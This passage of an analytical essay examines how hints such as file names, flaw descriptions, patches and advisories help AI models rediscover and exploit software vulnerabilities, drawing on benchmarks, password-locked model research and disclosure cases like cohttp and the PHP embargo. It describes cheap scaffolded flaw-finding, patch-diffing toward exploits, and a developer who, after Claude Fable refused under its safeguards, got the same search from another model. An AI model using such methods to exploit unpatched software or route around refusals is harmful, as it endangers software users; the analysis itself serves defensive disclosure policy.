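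The ten models were all cheap, and five were open-weight. Each ran four times on every flaw under two conditions, with and without first writing a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enter it, for a total of 7,600 runs.

The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four runs, with or without the briefing. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 with it and 36 without. Across all ten models, the briefing raised the success rate only from 52% to 54% and increased the number of other findings someone would have to check. A briefing a model writes for itself evidently helps far less than a hint from someone who knows the answer.

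Running each model four times instead of once helped more, finding about 12 to 20 more flaws per model. Mixing models helped further because they missed different flaws. Twelve runs spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. Someone who knows which file to search can therefore make up for weak models by running several of them several times, at about a dollar per flaw.

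The programming language made a large difference.

| Language | Flaws | Median model found | Best model found | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

These figures are for runs with the briefing. No model found 11 of the flaws in those runs, compared with 16 in runs without it. The missed flaws include subtle errors in how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checks certificates. The gap between languages remained when Simecek and colleagues compared only flaws in logins and permissions. They suggest that in JavaScript and PHP a reader can usually see in the file itself where untrusted data come in, whereas a flaw in C often depends on what many other functions have done first. If so, a file name is a weaker hint for C, because part of the evidence is in other files. Operating systems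 and encryption libraries are mostly written in C.

An AI scanner found all 95 flaws, so they are easier for AI to detect than a random selection would be. The study also can't measure false alarms, because every task contained a real flaw and nobody checked the findings that didn't match a known flaw.

### Does isolating the code do most of the work?

Semgrep says Fort's prompts described how the flaw works as well as where it was, which it calls "pulling the needle out of the haystack" before the test begins. It adds that finding a flaw after such hints means little without knowing how many false alarms came with it.

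Fort replies that a good scaffold isolates the code anyway. This is a fair point about files, since Anthropic's scaffold gave each copy of Mythos Preview a single file to start from. It is a weaker defence of Fort's first test, in which Fort gave the models a single function and told them what to look at.

Fort soon ran a better test, described in *System Over Model*, using a deliberately simple scanner built by AISLE. The scanner sends every file in a project through the same steps: a briefing, a search for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review. Given the whole FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines, five of six models found the flaw in at least two of three runs. On the repaired file, 17 of 18 runs correctly did not report the flaw. GPT-OSS-20b had failed all three of its runs on the repaired function in the earlier test but now passed all three, so the review steps helped.

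AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, using the smallest model in OpenAI's range. The scan took ten hours and flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. People reviewed the most promising 30 or 40 with the help of coding assistants and found that several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The company's model use for the whole weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

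This shows that a cheap model can find some flaws without being told where to look. It doesn't quite show that the model would have found the ones Anthropic found. Fort tested the known FreeBSD flaw one file at a time and argues that the result carries over to a scan of the whole kernel, since the scanner handles every file separately. That holds for noticing the flaw, but a full scan would have produced hundreds of reports, and someone would still have had to pick out the right one. Fort doesn't report that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

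In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security researcher outside the company, ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the vulnerable one. Both models seemed to miss the flaw. In repeated runs on the right file, however, Gemma 4 31B found it in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14.

There were still many false alarms. Gemma's first scan left 30 findings, and clearbluejar checked them all against the code and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the target. At the same number of findings per file, a scan of 35,000 files would produce about 21,000. Fort's kernel scan left far fewer, but it used a different model and covered a lot of code that never handles outside data. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the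 true finding in all five trials when clearbluejar supplied it separately. The whole exercise cost about $12.

By these figures, counted in lines, naming the FreeBSD file gives roughly 12 bits of information, and naming the function within it gives about five more. In Semgrep's test on FreeBSD, those last five bits turned almost constant failure into almost constant success. That is a bigger benefit than the previous section's arithmetic predicts, since a model can read the rest of the file for a few dollars. The simple search model assumes that the chance of recognising a flaw stays the same as the search narrows, but for language models it evidently rises. A follower can replace the last five bits for little money, since Vidoc got much the same benefit by dividing the file into 42 chunks, for under $30.

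The blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, carried an account by Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in 1998. In his open-source scaffold, a coordinating agent decides which specialist agent to run next, working from a written journal without ever reading the code. An early version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the analyst identified the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash. This was plainly a hinted rediscovery, and his guidance makes it hard to say how much the models contributed.

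After Provos improved the scaffold, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, found an 18-year-old flaw in one of them. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or GLM and $150 with Opus. These were new discoveries, made without anyone telling the models where to look. But he doesn't report how many investigations found nothing, and a smaller model he tried could not run the scaffold at all.

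Anthropic and AISLE also found the same vulnerability independently. The advisory for OpenSSL's April 2026 security release credited both, and AISLE had reported the vulnerability 63 days earlier, according to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

### Could the models have remembered the flaws?

Anthropic preferred zero-days for its own tests because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Rediscovery tests can't rule out memorisation once the flaw is public, because a model that has seen the advisory could pass without analysing anything.

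For the earliest tests, the dates mostly rule out the possibility that the models had read about the fixes. OpenBSD published its fix on 25 March 2026, and FreeBSD published its own a day later. OpenAI had released both GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and an open-weight model doesn't change once downloaded, so these models' successes in April cannot have come from reading about the fixes. Opus 4.6 was also on sale before the fixes appeared.

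GPT-5.5's release date is less reassuring, because it came out after Anthropic's announcement and may have been trained on coverage of the flaws. But it missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, even though that flaw was among the most widely discussed of the six. If it had been relying on that coverage, it would probably have found the flaw.

Simecek and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination, since all 95 flaws they used are public and some of the models they tested are recent. The GPT-OSS models again provide a partial check. AISLE only began scanning live projects in mid-2025, so these models could have seen few if any of the disclosures in training, yet GPT-OSS-120b still found 52 of the 95 flaws. The newest models may have remembered some of the flaws, but memory can't explain most of the result.

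The best test used the 26-year-old FreeBSD error, because AISLE ran other models on the file before publishing the error's details, so no model could have relied on a published description. Each of the six models found the error in at least two runs. This is only one flaw, though, and AISLE both chose it and graded the answers.

Knowledge of a flaw can also leak into a test through the people who design it. AISLE wrote its scanner after the FreeBSD flaw was public and tuned the prompts for memory errors in C, the kind of flaw it then found. That tuning is reasonable for scanning a kernel, but it still directs the search, and it would help much less with an unfamiliar kind of flaw. The dates above cannot rule out this sort of help.

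### Which steps the hint made cheap

A hint saves the most work in locating a flaw, including the work of checking false alarms. For simple flaws the saving may soon be smaller, because locating them without a hint is starting to take little compute. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of at most 3 billion parameters to name the vulnerable files in a project when told only the general category of flaw. On 500 tasks from 290 projects, the largest model performed nearly as well as GPT-5.5.

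Knowing where to look makes only some flaws easy to recognise. Any of a dozen inexpensive models can recognise the FreeBSD overflow when given the function, but most models given the same help missed the OpenBSD flaw. *Chai* (2026) asked coding agents to find two flaws in how the wolfSSL library checks certificates, in ten runs with the file named and ten without. Claude Opus 4.8 found the subtler flaw only once across all of its runs. The paper's own tool, which looks for cases where different programs disagree about the same certificate, found both flaws for a dollar or two each. A hint about this method would have helped the agents much more than the file name.

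A description of the flaw makes recognition easy even for very small models. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave models that fit on one graphics card a written description of each of ten flaws. Almost every run they examined named the right function and explained the flaw correctly, including the runs that failed. The difficulty was in producing an input that made the program crash. The smallest model managed this in 14 of 30 runs and the best ones in 21. (Benchmarks that vary the amount of information on purpose can separate these effects more cleanly.)

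None of the reproductions built a complete exploit. Fort told seven models which of the system's protections were missing, then asked how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. The models gave plausible plans, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Vidoc did not attempt the exploit. By June, Fort was claiming that AISLE matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but he explicitly excluded exploiting them from that claim.

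Other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage is in exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI could not tell how far ahead the model was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on one exploitation benchmark, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

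That advantage did not last long. GLM 5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners, and it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, in a comparison by Anthropic that *SoK* (2026) cites. Knowing the location of an unpatched flaw would therefore have been of limited use in April to an attacker with only open-weight models, but considerably more dangerous by August.

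## How much does each added piece of information help in controlled tests?

The tests on Mythos Preview's flaws varied the model, the scaffold and the number of attempts along with the information, so they can't show how much the information alone helped. Other researchers have kept the model and the flaws fixed and varied only what they told the model.

A lab that announces a finding can reveal where the answer is, how the lab got its model to produce it, and that a model succeeded. Nearly all the controlled experiments are about revealing where the answer is.

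### An early comparison with 15 flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws in websites, Python packages and other software. The agent had a browser, a terminal and web search. When it could read the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%).

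Both percentages are rough because there were so few flaws. The 95% confidence intervals are about 62% to 96% for the first and 1% to 30% for the second. The description clearly helped, but the true ratio could be much smaller than thirteen to one.

The costs are just as uncertain. With the description, a run cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, so each exploit cost about $8.80. Without it, the agent took nearly as many actions, so its one exploit would have cost roughly $260 over five attempts at each of the 15 flaws, about 30 times as much.

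Without help, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. This may be only weak evidence that the description also helps with exploitation. If the agent identified each flaw in just one of its five runs, a 40% success rate would produce only two exploits, which is close to the one observed.

Nine weaker models, including GPT-3.5, exploited nothing even with the descriptions.

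Later work found a smaller effect. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on flaws in web applications, and the best success rates were 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one. One agent did better without the description, because it was free to look for any flaw and found easier ones than the one described. The description made runs more expensive, possibly because the agents investigated more deeply.

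### Benchmarks that add information in steps

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. At the first level, the agent receives only the code. The second level adds a short description of the flaw, usually with its type, cause and approximate location. The third adds a record of the crash, with function names and line numbers, and the fourth adds the patch.

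Adding the description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate, from 3.5% of the flaws with the code alone to 9.4%. The median description was 24 words long, and the median project had about 387,000 lines. The crash record and the patch raised the rate much further. García-Carrasco and colleagues left both out of their own tests because they reveal parts of the solution, but a lab deciding what to publish needs to measure how much those revelations help.

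The description seemed to help less with the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model reproduced five of them without the description and eight with it. The smaller benefit could easily be due to chance. If it isn't, descriptions may work partly by helping a model recall flaws covered in its training data.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. The agents received either no information, the general class of weakness, the class and the title of the original report, or the whole report. Every agent did far better with the whole report than with no information. However, agents given the whole report also received a program that checked whether the exploit worked, so some of the improvement may come from knowing exactly what counted as success.

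*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, covers 110 flaws in 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. The hints for the web applications first name the vulnerable pages, then the type of flaw on each. The hints for the networks first provide a map, then the specific weaknesses.

The table compares the least and most informative conditions that have exact figures. Fang and colleagues required one success in five attempts, and Zhang and colleagues required one in three. The other rows give the success rate for a single attempt.

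| Test | Model | Least information | Success | Most information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | The software | 7% | Public description | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The code | 3.5% | Short description | 9.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The code and a running copy | 0% | Full report and checker | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom scaffold | The code and a running copy | 5% | Full report and checker | 67.5% |
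| Zhang and colleagues | o3, in OpenAI's Codex | The code and a running copy | 12.5% | Full report and checker | 47.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, web | GPT-5.5 | The site's address | 16.1% | Vulnerable pages and flaw types | 33.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, networks | GPT-5.5 | One entry point | 31.7% | Network map and weaknesses | 46.3% |

GPT-4.1 gained 6 points in one benchmark and 55 in another, probably in part because the reward reports include steps for reproducing the flaw. With only a short description, the agent has to construct a suitable input itself, which can be hard even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

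Telling an agent where a flaw is helps most when the agent would otherwise not reach it. In the web application tests, agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but 11% of those six away. Naming the vulnerable pages added almost 22 points for the system that benefited most.

Even with very detailed hints, agents often fail to produce a working exploit. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents receive a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and have to turn them into a working exploit. The two best models succeeded on 157 and 120 of the 898 flaws. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compared simple with detailed guidance and found some flaws that almost every model failed to exploit with either kind of guidance. Detail usually helped, but a few models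 succeeded with simple guidance after failing with a detailed write-up. Some of those reversals may be luck, since the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next.

### Can more computing replace the hint?

When Zhang and colleagues told the agents only the class of weakness, the combined value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. A searcher without such a vague hint may be able to replace it with little effort, because the standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 classes and the searcher could try them one at a time.

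Whether trying classes one by one is profitable depends on how many there are. When told each flaw's class, o3 in Codex found flaws worth $6,630, and running all 40 tasks cost about $98. Trying each of the 27 classes in the benchmark would cost about $2,600, which is still well below $6,630, but trying 1,000 would cost nearly $98,000.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a lack of specific hints. Across three runs without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the flaws in Liu and colleagues' web applications at least once, while an average single run with the most detailed hints found 33.0%. On the simulated networks, the figures were 43.9% and 46.3%. Anyone able to run the model three times would therefore have gained little from these hints, although they would have had to check the output of all three runs.

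As with the OpenBSD flaw, much depends on whether the searcher wants one particular flaw. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code of 139 projects and asked them to find, trigger and repair a flaw, without describing one. Each of the 920 tasks had a known flaw, but the agents got credit for any flaw they found and repaired. The limits were $10 and 90 minutes per task, but the last row shows results without the spending limit.

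| Model | Found and repaired any flaw | Found and repaired the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

An attacker who will accept any flaw already has a good chance of finding one without a hint, and a larger budget improves that chance. An attacker who needs a specific flaw still fails about three times in four. When the same models received an input that triggered the known flaw and a log of the crash, they repaired the flaw in 83% to 87% of cases. These rates overstate the value of the hint, because the models no longer had to find or trigger anything.

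Repeated attempts worked less well in an earlier round of this study. Shi and colleagues report that when an agent failed a task once, it failed again in the vast majority of cases unless someone explained what had gone wrong. A second attempt with such an explanation raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%.

With a short public description, the best 2026 models can produce a crash most of the time for flaws like those in the original CyberGym tasks. The highest score in Wang and colleagues' own tests was 22.0%, but *Feyospace-v1* (2026) cites developers' figures of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

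### What an elicitation recipe is worth

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied how easily someone can bring out an ability that a model has but does not show. The researchers trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Prompts that brought out these abilities without the password were very hard to find.

Further training often brought the ability back. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they all came from one narrow subject. Without demonstrations, the researchers could often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training rewards the good ones. This was less reliable, but it required only someone who could judge the answers.

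Failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When a lab reports that its model has done something new, others have a reason to try harder with the models they already have, and any worked examples the lab publishes may give them the demonstrations they need.

This argument is limited because the password-locked models had the ability by design, and the researchers caution that natural failures of elicitation may be different. Someone with a weaker model does not know whether the ability is hidden or missing. Another lab's success makes it more likely that the ability is hidden, but only to the extent that the two models are alike.

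Ordinary changes in how a model is run can matter as much as a hint about the flaw. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 7.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extended reasoning. That is a bigger gain than GPT-4.1 got from the descriptions, although Claude Sonnet 4 gained only a little from extra reasoning. The model o4-mini did badly partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which a better scaffold could probably fix.

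The scaffold affected o3's results too. Without any information, o3 found 12.5% of the BountyBench flaws when it ran in Codex and none when it ran in the researchers' own scaffold.

Some parts of a recipe are easy to guess, so publishing them may give little away. Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American, thinks most of OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof was meant to make the model put in the effort. Other parts barely help, such as the briefings that models wrote for themselves in HoF-Bench. No study here varies the recipe and the location together, so it is hard to say which helps a follower more.

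### What it is worth to know that some model succeeded

The "no hint" conditions in these benchmarks usually still contain a hint, because every task has a flaw in it. Wang and colleagues told the agent at every level that its files described a software vulnerability. The 3.5% success rate is therefore for an agent that had been told there was a flaw to find.

The same researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the latest versions of 431 projects, where nobody knew whether there was a flaw. It found seven new flaws in 1,748 programs, or 0.4 per hundred programs. GPT-5 found 22. Flaws were probably harder to find in these programs because Google's automated tests were already checking the projects continuously. Many of the programs may contain no flaw that either model could find. The benchmarks don't measure the effort of searching such programs.

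Mathematics offers a rough test of how much a published success helps others reproduce it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major open problems. Levent Alpoge then gave the problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which solved five within 24 hours. Alpoge used a generic prompt, cut off internet access and took precautions against leaks, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Fable and OpenAI's Sol also solved a sixth problem, on non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

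According to Alpoge, the two models found essentially the same argument for only one of his five problems. For the other four, Fable proved the same results in new ways, so it was apparently not reconstructing OpenAI's proofs from leaked details. The hint may have helped mainly by telling Alpoge which ten problems to try. OpenAI had to find those ten among others that it tried without success.

Nobody measured how often Fable would have solved these problems before the announcement. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had given GPT-5.5 one of the five a month earlier and seen little progress, but GPT-5.5 is a different model, and he may have given it less time. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have tried at least Sol on the problems with a similar budget. He also notes that people who try Fable or Sol on other unsolved problems succeed less often, as one would expect if the list of ten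 was itself a valuable hint.

Some mathematicians think a hint about direction would have been enough for people too. Nine of them, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, wrote a companion paper that traces OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture to ideas already in the literature. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had come together to look for one and spent a similar amount of time on it. (A reader's comment on Marcus's newsletter quotes the passage.) Her judgement is hard to test because she made it after seeing the answer.

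Apparently no one has documented a test of whether public models could re-prove the results in OpenAI's much larger October 2026 release once told that they were true. A good test would give the same model the same budget with and without that information, and include some problems that remain unsolved. It could also separate the effect of knowing that a proof exists from the effect of knowing whether it confirms or refutes the conjecture. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison has posted a public problem that asks models to prove that the conjecture fails, which tells them the direction. Comparing the results with those from a second version that asked models to prove or disprove the conjecture would show how much that one bit of information helps.

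## How quickly does a patch, an advisory or a rumour lead others to a flaw?

Researchers running controlled tests choose how much to tell the model. Software maintainers have less control over what they reveal, because fixing a flaw means giving the fix to everyone who uses the program, including attackers.

A diff is a list of the differences between a program's old and new versions. Suppose the old version copies a visitor's name into a space of fixed size, and the new version checks the name's length first. The extra line shows a reader which file contained the mistake, which value the program failed to check, and what sort of value would cause trouble. In the 2,000-file example, the diff gives all 11 bits needed to locate the file, plus a description of the flaw. Even very small models usually recognise a flaw when given a description of it.

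Attackers could use a patch to find the flaw it fixes long before language models existed. An input that the old version of a program accepts and the patched version rejects is a good candidate for triggering the flaw. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes software that found such inputs automatically. It compared a program before and after a patch, identified the checks the patch had added, and calculated inputs that would fail them. Without the source code, it produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update, though the paper counts inputs that only crash a program or make it leak data as exploits. Microsoft delivered its patches gradually, so anyone who received one early could attack people still waiting for it. One remedy the paper discusses is to send everyone the patch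 in encrypted form, then release the short key to all of them at once.

That method depended on finding a missing check. Language models can read a diff more or less as a programmer would, so they can also handle other kinds of fix. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the software developer Drew Silcock (2026), who says he is no security expert, writes that people point their agents at a project's code as soon as the project announces a security patch. The agents read recent changes until one looks like a security fix, then work back to the flaw and on to an exploit. Silcock advises maintainers to assume that an exploit may be circulating from the moment they announce a patch. An expert used to need days to find a fix buried among 300 unrelated changes, but an agent can work through them cheaply.

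Maintainers can also fix a flaw without saying that the change concerns security. Something similar happened by accident with Brotli, a compression library that many web programs use. According to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet*, OpenAI found and fixed a flaw in the library in February 2026, but nobody marked the change as a security fix and no patch shipped for eight months. The newsletter mentions no attacks during that time, so the missing label may have kept attackers away. It also left every user of the library exposed, because the people who would have distributed an urgent fix did not know they had one.

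### How soon the attacks come

The most quoted figure is the mean time from a patch to the first exploitation, from M-Trends, a yearly report by Google's security business. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) summarises it as falling from about 63 days in 2018–19 to zero in 2024 and −7 days now, which means that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, a week before the patch exists.

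Attackers who exploit a flaw before its patch is released cannot have learned about it from the patch, so the mean time from patch to exploitation is a poor guide to how quickly people learn about flaws from patches. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws 20 days before the patch and the other half six days after it. The mean is −7 days. If the early attacks come ten days earlier the next year, the mean drops to −12, although nobody has become quicker at learning from a patch.

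Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python code, nine hours after the advisory came out, even though nobody had published a proof of concept. For a flaw in Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, the first attempt came 20 hours after the advisory. Madhavapeddy found both cases in a quick search for examples of fast exploitation, so these delays are probably shorter than most.

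### The cohttp case

Anil Madhavapeddy is a professor of computer science at Cambridge and helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he had to repair cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and receive web traffic. The library had a path traversal flaw, which let visitors reach files outside the folder the server was meant to share.

He received the report privately, on a Slack channel, through the trading firm Jane Street. The release notes, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credit Sapphire Livingstone with the discovery, which involved Claude Fable.

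Before studying the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for other flaws in how the affected library handled file paths. Fable refused because its safeguards block such work for users outside Project Glasswing. He then asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which found several related flaws. His agent also built an exploit and tried it on a server on his own machine in under a minute.

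He and the reporter discussed possible fixes, and he quietly posted one in the project's public repository so that other developers could review it. Review usually takes several days, and he would normally expect to publish the release within two weeks. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated tools were monitoring public repositories, and he released the repaired version on 22 August.

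Madhavapeddy (2026) claimed on social media that agents can now produce exploits from the mere rumour of a bug, so the fix matters less than the knowledge that the bug exists. His own experiment supports a narrower claim, because DeepSeek had the affected code and the type of flaw, which together gave it a precise direction to search. A rumour that "cohttp has a security problem" would have given it neither. He also did not run the model without the hint, so it is unclear how much the hint helped. The cohttp library is small enough that an agent might have found the flaws from a general request to look for bugs.

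The ten minutes are evidence about a different question, because the fix was already public and anyone watching could read it. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because scanners have tried path traversal on web servers for decades without knowing what software the servers run. If Madhavapeddy's site normally received one such request a day, the chance of getting one in any given ten minutes would be below 1%. At one an hour it would be about 15%, and at six an hour over 60%. He doesn't give the normal rate. But he says the requests had the exact pattern of the bug, and his site was an obvious target for anyone who had just read his fix, so he may well be right.

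The post still persuaded prominent people. Willison wrote that this speed of discovery appears incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes, and that the projects need new processes if an issue can become an exploit so fast. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, writing that a "mere rumor" is enough for an agent to find an exploit. The rest of his short post only quotes Madhavapeddy and Willison, so all three opinions rest on one incident.

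Madhavapeddy's remedies include preparing fixes in private and releasing updates continuously, according to a reader's summary under Schneier's post. Another is "virtual patching", in which a service in front of a website blocks the attack before the site's owner has installed anything. Google can push small updates straight to Chrome users, but the OCaml developers do not control the machines where people run their code, so a quick release is only the first step. After cohttp 6.3.0 came out, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every version of cohttp in that Linux distribution as vulnerable, so an attacker could read the fix before Debian's users could install it.

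### What leaked before the PHP release

A larger test of embargoes came in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody found a concrete way to exploit it then, and the security team could not agree on a fix, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that a stranger could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported vulnerabilities later that month.

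The maintainers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October. The details stayed secret for ten weeks, and then most of them came out within a day. Two CVE numbers, which identify recorded vulnerabilities, leaked first. Silcock traces that leak to a forum user who apparently did not know about the embargo.

| Time (UTC) | What became public |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | Two CVE numbers, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
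| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's own notice that fixes for two critical flaws would follow the next day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | A video of Calif's exploit at work, which Calif published by mistake |
| 21 October, about 08:00 | Repaired packages from the software supplier Chainguard |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The official fixes and full details, a day earlier than planned |

The hints in the first two rows revealed little more than that PHP had two critical flaws. The video added only limited detail, but the PHP Foundation, quoted by Willison, says it helped people develop exploits faster. Chainguard's packages contained the fix itself. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up.

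Exploits were circulating before the official release, but there were so many disclosures in 23 hours that it is impossible to tell whether the CVE numbers alone would have led anyone to the flaws. Amazon also saw some exploitation before the embargo ended. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If those attacks came in the last few hours of the embargo, the attackers could also have learned of the flaws from the video or Chainguard's packages.

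Whittaker still thinks the embargo largely worked. The biggest hosting companies had received the patches in advance, and the mass attacks that he and others had expected did not come. He also puts this down to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and says the next ones may be easier.

Defenders also used the warning. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Shutting down a server requires no technical detail about the flaw, so even a bare notice can help anyone willing to lose a day's service.

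The publicity may have drawn more searchers to PHP. Two days after the patches came out, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that let attackers run code (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). This is consistent with Bostrom's attention hazard, but professional auditors were already examining PHP with AI models and might have found these flaws anyway.

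### Google's early notices

PHP's maintainers published their notice early because of a leak, but Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, publishes early notices by choice. Since 2025 it has announced each finding within a week of reporting it to the vendor. According to CyberScoop, the announcement lists the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the vendor's 90-day deadline for fixing the flaw.

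The older timetable otherwise still applies. A vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, and Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, as The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week* explains. The early notice addresses the delay that follows when products contain code from other projects, since their makers may take months to adopt an existing fix. A phone maker that learns a flaw has been reported in a component it uses can prepare for the patch, and outsiders can measure how long the fix takes to reach phones.

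One objection is that the notice shows attackers where to search. Google replies that it withholds any proof of concept and any technical information that would help them, SC Magazine UK reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reports that Google expected the policy to have no effect on exploitation. Vendors whose code nobody else builds on also object that they get public attention for a flaw only they can fix, with no downstream companies to benefit. Google's Tim Willis (2025) conceded this in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, but replied that such vendors account for a minority of Project Zero's reports and that one simple policy for everybody is worth the inconvenience.

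How much the notice helps an attacker depends on what he already believed. Most people assume that a web browser or a phone's operating system contains undiscovered flaws. If an attacker was already 95% sure of finding one there, the notice raises his expected return on a first attempt by only about 5%. If he had put the chance at 10% for a small, well-tested library, the notice raises that return tenfold. Google's expectation was therefore reasonable for Project Zero's reports, which mostly cover large products, but it would be less reasonable for a lab whose agents search thousands of small libraries.

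The dates also help a watcher, who can learn from the product's name and the deadline which project to monitor and for how long. If the project develops its fixes in public, as cohttp did, the watcher can wait for a suspicious change and work out the flaw from it. In 2025 this took a person with time to spare, but an agent can now watch many projects at once. A project can largely prevent this by preparing the fix in private.

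Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, doubts that any wording is safe. Discussing warnings from intelligence agencies, he argues that a warning too vague to help an AI would be pointless to issue. The PHP shutdowns are a counterexample, since the website owners acted on a notice with almost no detail. Robinson also compares the problem to traffic analysis, in which a spy who cannot read an encrypted message still learns from what its recipients do next. An observer can likewise learn something when a development team suddenly drops its other work, even if the team says nothing.

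### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in software that many products share. The proposal drew on the two months OpenAI had spent, according to its *Patch the Planet*, leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies. Zorz (2026) describes the stages of the procedure in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

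1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also turn frontier models on the fix, to look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
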